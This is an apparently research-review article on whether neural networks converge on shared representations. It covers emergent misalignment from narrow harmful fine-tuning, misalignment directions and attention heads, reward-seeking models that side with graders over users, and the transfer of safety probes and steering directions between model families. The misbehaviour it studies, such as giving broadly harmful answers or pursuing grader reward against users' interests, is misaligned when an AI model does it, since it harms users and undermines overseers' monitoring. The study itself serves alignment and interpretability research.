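In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argued that previous studies disagreed largely because they had tested different claims. Two models that agree on all distances must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every set of neighbours, but neither implication holds in reverse. The Platonic hypothesis predicts agreement on all distances, but its main evidence is neighbour overlap, which is a much weaker criterion. Spanning trees and sets of ten neighbours are both weaker criteria than the full order of distances, and neither determines the other.

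Shi and colleagues also reran parts of each study. To examine the effect of scale, they measured overlap at k = 10 on collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. The median for vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The fall per doubling depended on the kind of pair:

| Pair | Overlap left after each doubling of the collection |
|---|---|
| Language models from different seeds (Pythia-410M) | 99% |
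| Two vision models | 86% |
| A vision model and a language model | 67% |
| Expected by chance | 50% |

They attribute at least part of the collapse to scale, because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger collection. But every pair in the table had the same change of scale, and pairs that differed only in their seed lost almost no overlap. Vision and language models must therefore differ more at short distances, which supports the conclusion that they share mainly coarse structure. This shared structure exceeds chance, since over the same range their overlap rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times.

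Tree overlap added little to neighbour overlap. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those the trees shared. In the five-word example, every link except dog–car is of this kind. Links between inputs that are not nearest neighbours matched more often than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

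Their objection to the Aristotelian result concerns calibration. The layers with the highest chance scores largely determine the value of c, and they need not be the layers that match best. If chance scores grow quickly with model size, calibration can remove a real trend. The table shows the correlation between language-model size and the highest CKA score in four families:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
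|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they calibrated CKA at one fixed layer instead, the trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons include only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Huh and colleagues had also trimmed extreme activation values before comparing models. Without that step, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ reversed for both CKA and neighbour overlap, so even the neighbour-overlap trend, which all sides accept, is not robust in every family.

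### Changing only the training data

The models in this dispute differ in design, objective and data at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of data alone. The original study came close to testing this. Of its 78 vision models, 49 had the same design and objective, and each of these was trained on a different image collection, some of them synthetic. But Huh and colleagues grouped all 78 models by ability rather than by dataset. If the weaker groups contained many networks trained on synthetic images, the stronger models may have agreed partly because they had all learned from photographs.

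In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the first layers of a network trained on photographs of objects to the last layers of one trained on photographs of places. With a learned linear layer between them, the combined network still performed well. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

A more controlled study comes from Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*. They trained identical networks on independent datasets from the same source. In the simplest case, a two-layer linear network learns to predict y = w·x + noise, where x has d coordinates and the training set has n examples. Let α = n/d, and let S be the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the entries of w divided by that of the noise. For large networks that start from small weights, and under simplifying assumptions about the inputs,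 the correlation between two networks' hidden representations is

ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) when α is above 1

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) when α is below 1

| Examples per input coordinate (α) | ρ when S = 1 | ρ when S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Cleaner data always increases agreement, but more data does not always do so. Agreement falls to zero at α = 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly, including its noise. The noise differs between the two datasets, so the representations differ too.

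Umar and Laio found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They trained pairs of identical networks from the same starting weights on non-overlapping parts of one image collection. Agreement was higher when fewer labels were wrong, and lowest near the point where the networks could only just fit their training data. In their synthetic tests, agreement could also differ between networks with the same test error.

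In these experiments, both training sets come from one source and contain the same regularities. They differ only in which examples they include, which is closer to chance than to contingency. The experiments show that networks trained on separate samples can develop similar geometry, but they don't test whether networks trained on data from separate sources would.

More data may also fail to produce agreement if the objective leaves the geometry undetermined. For example, halving one coordinate of a network's representation and doubling the weight applied to it changes the distances between representations but not the outputs. Shi and colleagues studied this in linear networks that compress their inputs and reconstruct them, giving each run its own initial weights and training sample. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs met the preset standard for agreement on neighbours,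 distances or CKA at any finite sample size. When they also penalized large weights, agreement was reliable from 4,096 examples upwards. The result doesn't carry over fully to more realistic networks, since all 96 pairs of image networks trained on 250,000 examples agreed on neighbours even without the penalty.

For language models, the evidence about the effect of the amount of data is indirect. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single point, and found that they agreed more about the neighbours of common English words than of rare ones. The disagreement grew roughly in proportion to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency, as would happen if the models estimated each word's position from a limited number of examples. But common and rare words differ in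 other ways, and nobody retrained a model after changing a word's frequency.

Their theory could also explain why neighbourhoods might match when distances do not. If each model represents an object as a sum of its attributes, objects that share many attributes will be neighbours in every model. But the distances also depend on how much weight a model gives each attribute, which can vary with the model's data and objective.

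### Whether the models are independent

Models that start from different random weights are still not independent lineages if they learned from the same web pages or from text that another model wrote, or if one was distilled from the other. The closest biological parallel is direct gene transfer between bacteria, which can give two distant lineages the same trait even though they neither inherited it from a common ancestor nor evolved it separately.

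The models in the Platonic dispute are far from independent. The 204 pairs combine 17 vision models with 12 language models from only three families. Models within a family generally share a corpus, and OpenLLaMA is a deliberate reproduction of LLaMA. No one in the dispute has measured how much training data the models share or how much of it is the output of other models. Koepke and colleagues say only that broad agreement between vision and language models is expected because their internet data overlaps.

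One result does suggest that shared data matters. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a set of vision models trained on images together with their captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did. This agreement fell after CLIP was trained further to classify images without captions. CLIP had learned from text during its original training, which partly explains its agreement with language models.

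A language model and a vision model that never saw text have little direct overlap in their training data. Their data are still related, because people tend to photograph and write about the same things, but shared documents can't explain the agreement between the models. This agreement also falls sharply when it is measured on large collections. Models of the same modality agree more strongly, which could mean that they converge on finer detail or that they learned from much of the same data. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could train models of one design on corpora that share different amounts of text, with several seeds for each. If agreement fell to the vision–language level as the shared text disappeared, that text would account for most of the finer agreement.

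### Why similar geometry does not establish a shared circuit

A measure of geometry compares the results that networks have computed by a particular layer, but it does not show how the earlier layers reached those results or what the later layers do with them. For example, one network might find the remainder of a sum by rotating points around a circle, and another by looking up each pair of numbers in a stored table. If both represented each answer in the same way at some layer, their neighbour overlap and CKA at that layer would be perfect.

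Averaging activations over a text also hides many circuits. To compare a caption with an image, Huh and colleagues averaged the language model's activations over all the words of the caption. Induction heads and name movers act at particular positions in the text, and averaging mixes these positions together. The average mostly reflects the subject of the caption, so two models could have similar averages even if they track names by different methods.

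*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that identical behaviour need not come from the same underlying structure. Transducers are abstract machines that receive inputs, update a hidden state and produce outputs. Some simple behaviours can be implemented in several ways, with no map between the implementations' states that preserves how they work, even approximately. But if the machines are linear, use the fewest possible dimensions and behave almost alike, their states do correspond approximately. Large neural networks are neither linear nor as small as possible, so this second result would apply to them only if training led them to contain such a minimal machine.

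Fine detail may matter more for monitoring a model than the broad categories on which models agree. A truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question share a subject and most of their words, so a similarity score that mostly reflects subject matter could be high even if two models separate such answers differently. Researchers can test for this directly by comparing the models' representations only across answers to the same question. Steering or activation patching could then show whether the models also use the distinction in the same way.

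## Misalignment produced by different fine-tuning datasets

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful data from one narrow area can make it behave harmfully in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues found it by accident in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Edward Turner and colleagues then produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. If all these datasets cause misalignment through the same internal feature, a developer could monitor that feature without knowing which data caused the misalignment.

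The datasets differ in form as well as in subject. In the sports data, the assistant tells a first-time skydiver to skip the extensive training. In the financial data, it recommends cryptocurrency to a parent who asked about a savings account. In the code data, the user supplies an unfinished program and the assistant completes it by adding code that contains a security flaw, such as a web address filter that also accepts look-alikes of the company's address.

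A model can fit any of these datasets without misbehaving in general. One that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise harmless, for example, would fit the medical data just as well as a broadly misaligned one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the training task. If so, all the datasets push models towards broad misalignment for the same reason, and one might expect the resulting models to be similar internally.

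### Computing a misalignment direction

Researchers usually look for the shared feature by comparing a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compute the direction for one layer as

v = (1/N) × Σ (mᵢ − aᵢ), summed over N prompts

Here mᵢ is the model's average activation over the tokens of a misaligned answer to prompt i, and aᵢ is the same average for an aligned answer. They then rescale v to length 1. The cosine similarity of two such directions is 1 if they are the same, close to 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

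In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had nearly the same misalignment direction. According to Li and colleagues, cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Haseeb and Tahir add that Soligo's team could suppress misaligned behaviour in one fine-tuned model using a direction from another.

A high cosine is weaker evidence than it seems, because v contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of answers. Suppose misaligned answers are also blunter. Two models represent bluntness along the same coordinate, the third, but represent harm along different ones:

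Model 1: v = (1, 0, 2)

Model 2: v = (0, 1, 2)

cosine = (1×0 + 0×1 + 2×2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8

These directions have a cosine of 0.8 even though their harm components are perpendicular. Steering model 1 with its own direction would make it more harmful, so a successful steering test wouldn't reveal the problem. Ablating one model's direction in the other is more informative. Ablating a unit vector v means replacing each activation h with h − (h·v)v, which removes the component of h along v. Ablating model 2's direction in model 1 would change model 1's bluntness but not its harm coordinate. The suppression across models is therefore better evidence of a shared feature than the cosines are.

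### Three fine-tunes with the same attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the similarity extends from directions to components. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, separately on the medical, financial and sports advice. They used LoRA, which freezes the base model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. On 168 prompts outside the training topics, the medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

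To find the heads involved, the researchers copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the base model. They measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads in the earlier layers, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18 ranked in the top five for all three models. If each model's top five were drawn at random, the expected number of heads shared by all three would be 5 × (5/368)², or about 0.001.

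Random draws are a generous comparison, though, because some heads may strongly influence layer 23 whatever the model has learned, and these would rank high after any fine-tuning. Haseeb and Tahir could have tested this with a fourth model, which they fine-tuned on harmless medical advice, but they report no ranking of its heads.

They next had each fine-tuned model write answers while they replaced the outputs of its own top five heads with the outputs those heads would have given in the base model. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

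| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, model unchanged | Top five heads reverted | Random heads reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, so the models had not simply broken down. The effect is much weaker in the medical model, where more than half of the misalignment remained and the advantage over random heads could be as small as 1.7 percentage points. This fits an earlier measurement, in which moving all five heads into the base model produced about half of the full shift towards the misalignment direction for the financial and sports models, but only about a fifth for the medical one. Each set of five includes two heads that the three models don't all share, so the table can't show how much the three shared heads contribute.

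The swaps between models concern only those three heads. Let S be the average log-probability per token of a prewritten misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. Haseeb and Tahir measured S in the normal model, with the three heads reverted to the base model, and with their outputs taken from another fine-tune:

recovery = (S with swapped heads − S with reverted heads) / (S normal − S with reverted heads)

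In the financial model, S was 0.013 normally, −0.107 with reverted heads and −0.037 with heads from the medical model. Reverting the heads therefore lowered S by 0.120, and the medical model's heads restored 0.070 of that, a ratio of 0.58. The table shows averages of the ratios for individual prompts, which differ slightly from a ratio of averages.

| Source of the heads' outputs | Recovery in the medical model | Recovery in the financial model | Recovery in the sports model |
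|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | – | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Financial | 1.10 | – | 1.04 |
| Sports | 1.19 | 0.98 | – |

A value near 1 means that the borrowed heads had about the same effect as the model's own. The averages cover a wide spread, from 0.02 to 2.73 on single prompts. On one prompt, reverting the heads made all three models favour the misaligned answer more, so the heads don't always increase misalignment.

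Both the reversion and the swaps used only nine test prompts. The swaps measured preferences between fixed answers, all written by the medical model. Haseeb and Tahir don't claim that the swaps would work the same way when a model writes freely, or that the heads perform identical computations. A head's output also depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so a head can behave differently after fine-tuning even if its weights have hardly changed. All three runs used the same seed, so the experiments didn't measure the effect of chance.

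### Advice and code

Li and colleagues added datasets that make the same three advice datasets look less representative. The additions included the original insecure code and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, in which the assistant says, for example, that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. They also changed the format of some datasets but kept the content. The recorder answer became a Python function that returns the same sentence, and the insecure code became a conversation in which the assistant recommends the flawed filter.

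They then extracted misalignment directions from fine-tunes of two models with 32 billion weights, Olmo 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and compared them at every layer.

| Base model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
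| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The 2025 result holds among the conversational datasets but not outside that group. Format seems to matter more than content. The direction from the medical data is closer to the direction from the aesthetic data, which expresses harmless preferences such as liking bad music, than to the direction from the code version of the medical data.

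Part of the drop could be measurement error. Models trained on the code versions gave misaligned answers 52.5% less often on average, so their directions may be less precise, and imprecision pulls cosines towards zero. Comparing two fine-tunes on the same dataset with different seeds would show how high a cosine to expect, but Li and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

The ablation result is harder to attribute to imprecision. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating the misalignment direction found in that model reduced the rate to 1.30%, while ablating the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Ablating a direction unrelated to misalignment should have made little difference. Perhaps the insecure-code direction overlaps with something that restrains the medical model, but the experiment can't establish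 this, and it didn't include a random direction as a control. Whatever the explanation, a developer who removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model would have more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers.

Li and colleagues argue that misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts, as any other learned behaviour would. They took 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and measured how far each lay from the average training prompt in the base model's activations. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the nearer prompts. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of base model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the relationship was strongest, so the answer to a single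 prompt is less predictable than −0.73 suggests. The distances come from the base model, so how that model already represents prompts partly determines which ones will get misaligned answers.

In the same activation space, the medical, financial and sports data lie close together, and insecure code lies far away. Haseeb and Tahir used those three advice datasets, so the heads they found are evidence about fine-tuning on similar data. Their result is consistent with the low cosines. A model trained on insecure code might use the same heads to write a different direction. Ranking the heads of Qwen2.5-3B after fine-tuning on insecure code, and again after fine-tuning on medical advice rewritten as code, would show whether that model uses the same heads in both cases.

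The direction also predicts harmfulness unreliably within a single model. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight test questions. This barely changed the questions' meaning but moved the harmfulness scores by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100. In three models, the correlation between these changes and the activations' position along the misalignment direction was 0.69, 0.34 and −0.06. Directions they had fitted separately to each model and dataset to predict harmfulness did better, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.75.

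### Persona features

Another explanation for the similarity is that different datasets bring out the same character. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and harmful training data may make a malicious one more prominent. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to examine how fine-tuning had changed a model's activations. According to Li and colleagues, Wang's team found "misaligned persona features" that can steer emergent misalignment. Runjin Chen and colleagues calculated a direction without harmful training data, by taking the difference between a model's activations under an evil system prompt and a kind one. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models along such directions.

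Li and colleagues think the persona account goes too far. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with their base models, which were either told to be evil or given eight examples of evil answers. Distance from the training data predicted harmfulness well in the fine-tuned models, where the correlation averaged −0.75. It averaged −0.08 with the evil prompt and 0.43 with the examples. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't give a model a general evil persona.

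Olmo was an exception to these averages, with a correlation of −0.66 under the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning. The comparison also tests only one version of the persona account. An instruction to be evil is present in every conversation, so it should affect all questions to some extent. A feature strengthened by fine-tuning could instead respond mainly to prompts that resemble the training data, which would produce the pattern Li and colleagues observed. Measuring a persona feature directly, in models fine-tuned on advice and in models fine-tuned on code, would better test whether both kinds of data act through it.

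### Parallelism from a shared base model

Whichever account is right, the similarities among fine-tunes of one base model are parallelism at most. The heads in layers 18 and 21, and the layers that respond to their outputs, existed before the harmful training. If a persona feature was already there too, several datasets could have strengthened it independently, much as related populations often adapt through gene variants inherited from a common ancestor. The repeated change is real, but the base model's history may explain its form.

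A shared base model doesn't guarantee similar results either. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-weight model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and let it choose the rewards for its own answers. The resulting personalities ranged from a "Party loyalist" to one that claimed human-like feelings. Because the model set its own rewards in each run, no fixed reward pushed the runs toward the same result. This was a toy project, but it suggests that models fine-tuned on harmful advice resemble one another partly because their training data pushed them the same way.

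| Fine-tunes that share a mechanism | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Same base model and data, different seeds | Chance has little effect |
| Same base model, harmful and harmless data in the same format | The mechanism isn't specific to misalignment |
| Same base model, harmful data on different subjects | Parallelism, if harmless data don't produce the mechanism |
| Separately pretrained base models, harmful data | Convergence, if the base models are independent |

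Showing convergence would require base models with different initial weights and training corpora that share little text. Researchers would also have to match heads by what they do, because head numbers would no longer correspond between models. There is already some agreement in behaviour across model families. Li and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in Qwen, Gemma and Olmo models, and harmfulness declined with distance from the training data in all of them. They compared directions only between fine-tunes of the same base model, but other researchers have tried moving misalignment directions between model families.

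### Traits that spread during reinforcement learning

All the harmful fine-tuned models above learned by imitating written answers. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is closer to natural selection, because the model's answers vary and some affect its future behaviour more than others. In late 2026, several groups described this process with equations from evolutionary biology.

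*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

change in a trait's average = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Its first test trained a simple table of action probabilities. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the trait was correlated with that quality but played no part in the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If no action displayed the trait, it couldn't spread at all.

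That makes the outcome depend on the starting model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the push that a behaviour receives from one batch of training as

push = c × π × A

where π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, A is their average advantage in reward and c is a constant of the training method. A behaviour present in 10% of answers gets ten times the push of an equally rewarding one present in 1%. With c fitted on a single run, a related equation predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Two models with the same rewards can therefore develop differently because one of them started with more of some behaviour.

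More varied training may counteract this dependence. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that it makes models more likely to seek reward, which means working out what will be rewarded instead of relying on behaviour that happens to score well. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates. With one environment, all 1,000 can reinforce both a trick that works only there and a general strategy such as reward-seeking. With 100 environments, only ten updates can reinforce each trick, while all 1,000 can still reinforce the general strategy. In the post's toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

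Evidence from full-size models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and another party, such as its users, wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried the same test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two models differ in their data, design and training, so the disagreement doesn't show which of these matters. Because the four versions of o3 came from one run, they also can't show whether independent runs would become reward-seeking.

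In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced the Trait Selection Decomposition framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It measures the training pressures that change how common a trait is over the course of training. If varied training made reward-seeking common in many separate models, their behaviour would have converged, but they could still use different circuits to recognize what their graders reward and act on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* comes a little closer to mechanisms, because it also applies the Price equation to traits defined by a model's activations. The equation tracks how such a trait changes during training, but researchers would still need activation patching to find which components produce it.

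## Transferring safety probes and steering directions between model families

A probe or steering direction has meaning only in the activation space of the model it came from, and the activation spaces of different model families usually have different numbers of dimensions. Researchers who want to reuse a direction in another model therefore have to translate it first. In 2026 several groups tried this with directions for truthfulness, sentiment and harmful content.

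### Fitting a map between two models

The usual translation is a linear map. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, gave the same text x to two models, A and B, and recorded each model's activation at the last token. They then fitted a matrix M_AB and an offset b_AB that predict B's activation from A's:

h_B(x) ≈ M_AB h_A(x) + b_AB

They fitted the map with ridge regression, which minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large entries in the matrix. They used 12,800 texts made from Wikipedia sentences, with no labels for truthfulness or sentiment. If they had used labelled true and false statements, the map could have learned to connect the two models' versions of the concept directly, and a successful transfer would be weak evidence that the models were already similar. A map fitted on neutral text can carry a concept across only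 if the two models' representations of ordinary text already line up in the relevant directions.

They fitted a second map, M_BA, in the opposite direction. It isn't the inverse of M_AB, which has no inverse when the models have different numbers of coordinates.

A steering direction δ changes A's activation from h_A to h_A + δ. Mapping both states into B and subtracting gives the matching change in B:

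(M_AB(h_A + δ) + b_AB) − (M_AB h_A + b_AB) = M_AB δ

The offset cancels, so the forward map carries a steering direction. A probe follows a different rule because it turns an activation into a score, w·h_A. To compute that score from B's activation, one has to estimate A's activation first, which takes the reverse map:

w·h_A ≈ w·(M_BA h_B + b_BA) = (M_BAᵀ w)·h_B + w·b_BA

The probe for B is therefore M_BAᵀ w, where ᵀ swaps the matrix's rows and columns. The last term adds the same constant to every score, so it doesn't affect which texts score higher.

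For a small example, suppose B's activations are the same as A's except that the first coordinate is ten times as large. Take (1, 1) as both the steering direction and the probe in A:

| | In A | In B, by the correct rule | In B, by the other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering direction | (1, 1) | (10, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Probe | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Probe score for the same text | (1, 1)·(2, 3) = 5 | (0.1, 1)·(20, 3) = 5 | (10, 1)·(20, 3) = 203 |

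With the wrong rule, the first coordinate dominates the second. The two rules agree only when the map only rotates the space. The choice can matter a great deal in real models. When Sadeghi and Becker used the forward map to transfer probes to Gemma, the probes performed close to chance, while the correct rule preserved most of their performance.

### Results in Llama, Qwen and Gemma

The experiments used three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and read and steered each at one layer slightly before the middle. The truthfulness data came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false reference answers, and the sentiment data came from positive and negative Yelp reviews.

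Sadeghi and Becker scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text that has the concept than to a randomly chosen text that lacks it. Chance is 0.5. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how strongly the model favoured the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of a positive word after "Overall, the experience was". They compared steering directions at strengths that altered the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same small amount, so that no direction could show a larger effect just because it changed the model more overall.

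Two ratios compare a direction from A with B's own:

probe ratio = (AUROC of A's probe in B − 0.5) / (AUROC of B's own probe − 0.5)

steering ratio = (effect of A's direction in B) / (effect of B's own direction)

| Source → target | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
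| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance after transfer. Steering kept less than probing in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all except sentiment from Llama to Qwen. But nine comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set before the experiment, 0.8 for strong sharing and 0.5 for weak sharing, mostly because the steering ratio fell between them. By the same criteria, the models shared both the probe and the steering direction in two comparisons and only the probe in one.

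The gap is also smaller than the table suggests, because AUROC can't rise much once it is close to 1. If B's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the transferred one has 0.89, the ratio of their scores above chance (0.5) is 0.39/0.46, or 0.85. But the transferred probe keeps only about 70% of the distance between the two classes relative to their spread. On that scale the actual probes kept 65% to 79%, and they beat steering in nine comparisons instead of 11.

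Some of the loss in steering may come from the map, which explained 48% to 70% of the variance in B's activations on new neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The 12 comparisons also reuse the same three models, so a peculiarity of Gemma, for instance, would affect eight of the comparisons.

The results were clearer for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker built a direction that separates questions a model could answer correctly from those it couldn't. Steering along it makes the model say "I don't know" more often. Transferred probes for this concept kept 89% to 96% of their performance. On questions where the target model was wrong and unsure, transferred steering directions increased "I don't know" answers by only 30% to 79% as much as the model's own direction did. The probes transferred better than the steering directions in all six model pairs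 on either scale.

### Why reading a concept can transfer better than changing it

Even within one model, the best direction for reading a concept is often a poor one for changing it. Let Δ be the difference between the average activations of true and false answers, and let Σ describe how much answers of the same kind vary. Sadeghi and Becker tested a family of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w gives little weight to coordinates that vary for unrelated reasons. When λ is very large, w points along Δ.

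Suppose Δ is (1, 1), but the first coordinate has a variance of 9 among answers of the same kind and the second has a variance of 1. With λ = 0, w is proportional to (1/9, 1). This direction separates true from false answers better than Δ does, because it gives the noisy coordinate little weight. But if later layers compute the answer mainly from the first coordinate, steering along w will hardly change the answer.

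The results in real models were similar. The best truthfulness probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97, but probes close to them steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as Δ. In Gemma, steering along Δ worked even though it was nearly useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60. The contrast was weaker for sentiment, where the best probes steered about as well as Δ. Directions between the two steered better than either.

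The same distinction suggests why probes work better than steering directions after translation. Two models given the same text will both encode a lot of information about it, and a probe can use any of that information that correlates with the concept. A steering direction works only if the new model's later layers respond to it. Errors in the map probably matter more for steering too. A probe reduces the activation to one number, so many errors only add some noise to the score. Steering with a mapped direction pushes the model along every error in that direction, and the resulting side effects count toward the permitted limit. The study didn't measure how much each reason contributes.

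A direction transferred from another model can also work without resembling the new model's own. Of the sentiment directions transferred into Gemma from Llama and Qwen, one had a cosine similarity of −0.02 with Gemma's Δ and the other −0.17, yet they steered about 70% as strongly as Δ did. Cosine similarity alone would have made the transfer look like a failure.

### Misalignment directions and random controls

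A transferred direction can also appear to work when it is only disrupting the model. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, ran the controls needed to detect this. Syed fine-tuned small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families on the same insecure code, training that can cause misbehaviour well beyond programming. For each model, the direction v was the average activation over 115 prompts after fine-tuning minus the average before. Syed then subtracted either the model's own v or one mapped from another family while the fine-tuned model answered the same prompts.

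Syed counted the answers that contained unsolicited code. He repeated each test with control directions of the same length as the tested one: a random direction, a direction perpendicular to the tested one, and a direction from the wrong layer or the wrong source model. The tested direction counted as specific only if every control reduced the count by less than half as much.

| Source of the direction | Steered model | Answers with code, before | After | Controls that did at least half as well |
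|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 70 | 32 | None |
| Llama | Llama | 83 | 32 | None |
| Ministral | Ministral | 55 | 17 | None |
| Gemma | Gemma | 49 | 28 | Random, with one seed out of four |
| Qwen | Llama | 79 | 33 | All three |
| Gemma | Qwen | 70 | 27 | Random and wrong layer or source |
| Qwen | Ministral | 55 | 30 | Random and perpendicular |
| Gemma | Llama | 79 | 56 | All three |
| Gemma | Ministral | 55 | 35 | All three |
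| Ministral | Llama | 82 | 69 | All three |

Within a model, the direction was specific in three families and borderline in Gemma. Between families, six of the 12 possible transfers reduced the count by 13 to 46 answers, and the other six barely changed it. In all six successful transfers, a random direction reduced the count at least half as much as the mapped one. Syed concludes that directions mapped between families influence behaviour without targeting misalignment.

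The length of the mapped directions may explain part of this. Random directions as long as Llama's own v barely changed Llama's answers, but random directions as long as the one mapped from Qwen produced at least half of a 46-answer reduction. Since both tests steered the same model, the mapped direction was probably much longer than v, and adding a long enough vector in almost any direction disrupts a model. Syed's map was also less reliable than Sadeghi and Becker's because it came from only the 115 test prompts. Each activation has more than a thousand coordinates, so a map can fit that few examples closely without being accurate elsewhere.

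A claim that a steering direction transfers between models needs a comparison with a random direction of equal length. Suppose the transferred direction cuts the number of harmful answers from 80 to 40, and the random one cuts it to 45. Only five of the 40 prevented answers are evidence that the models share anything, because any disturbance of that size would have prevented the other 35. Such a disturbance would probably also damage useful abilities.

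A random direction is more likely to look like a successful transfer on some measures than on others. Inserting code into an unrelated answer is unusual, so most disturbances would reduce it. A preference for true over false answers can move either way, so a random direction is less likely to appear to work. Sadeghi and Becker report a random control for steering across models only for the "I don't know" direction. In Gemma, a random direction raised the rate of "I don't know" on uncertain errors by 1 percentage point, compared with 10 points for the direction from Llama and 7 for the one from Qwen. In Qwen, a random direction added 9 points and the one from Llama only 12. By Syed's standard, the transfer to Gemma was specific, but the transfer from Llama to Qwen wasn't.

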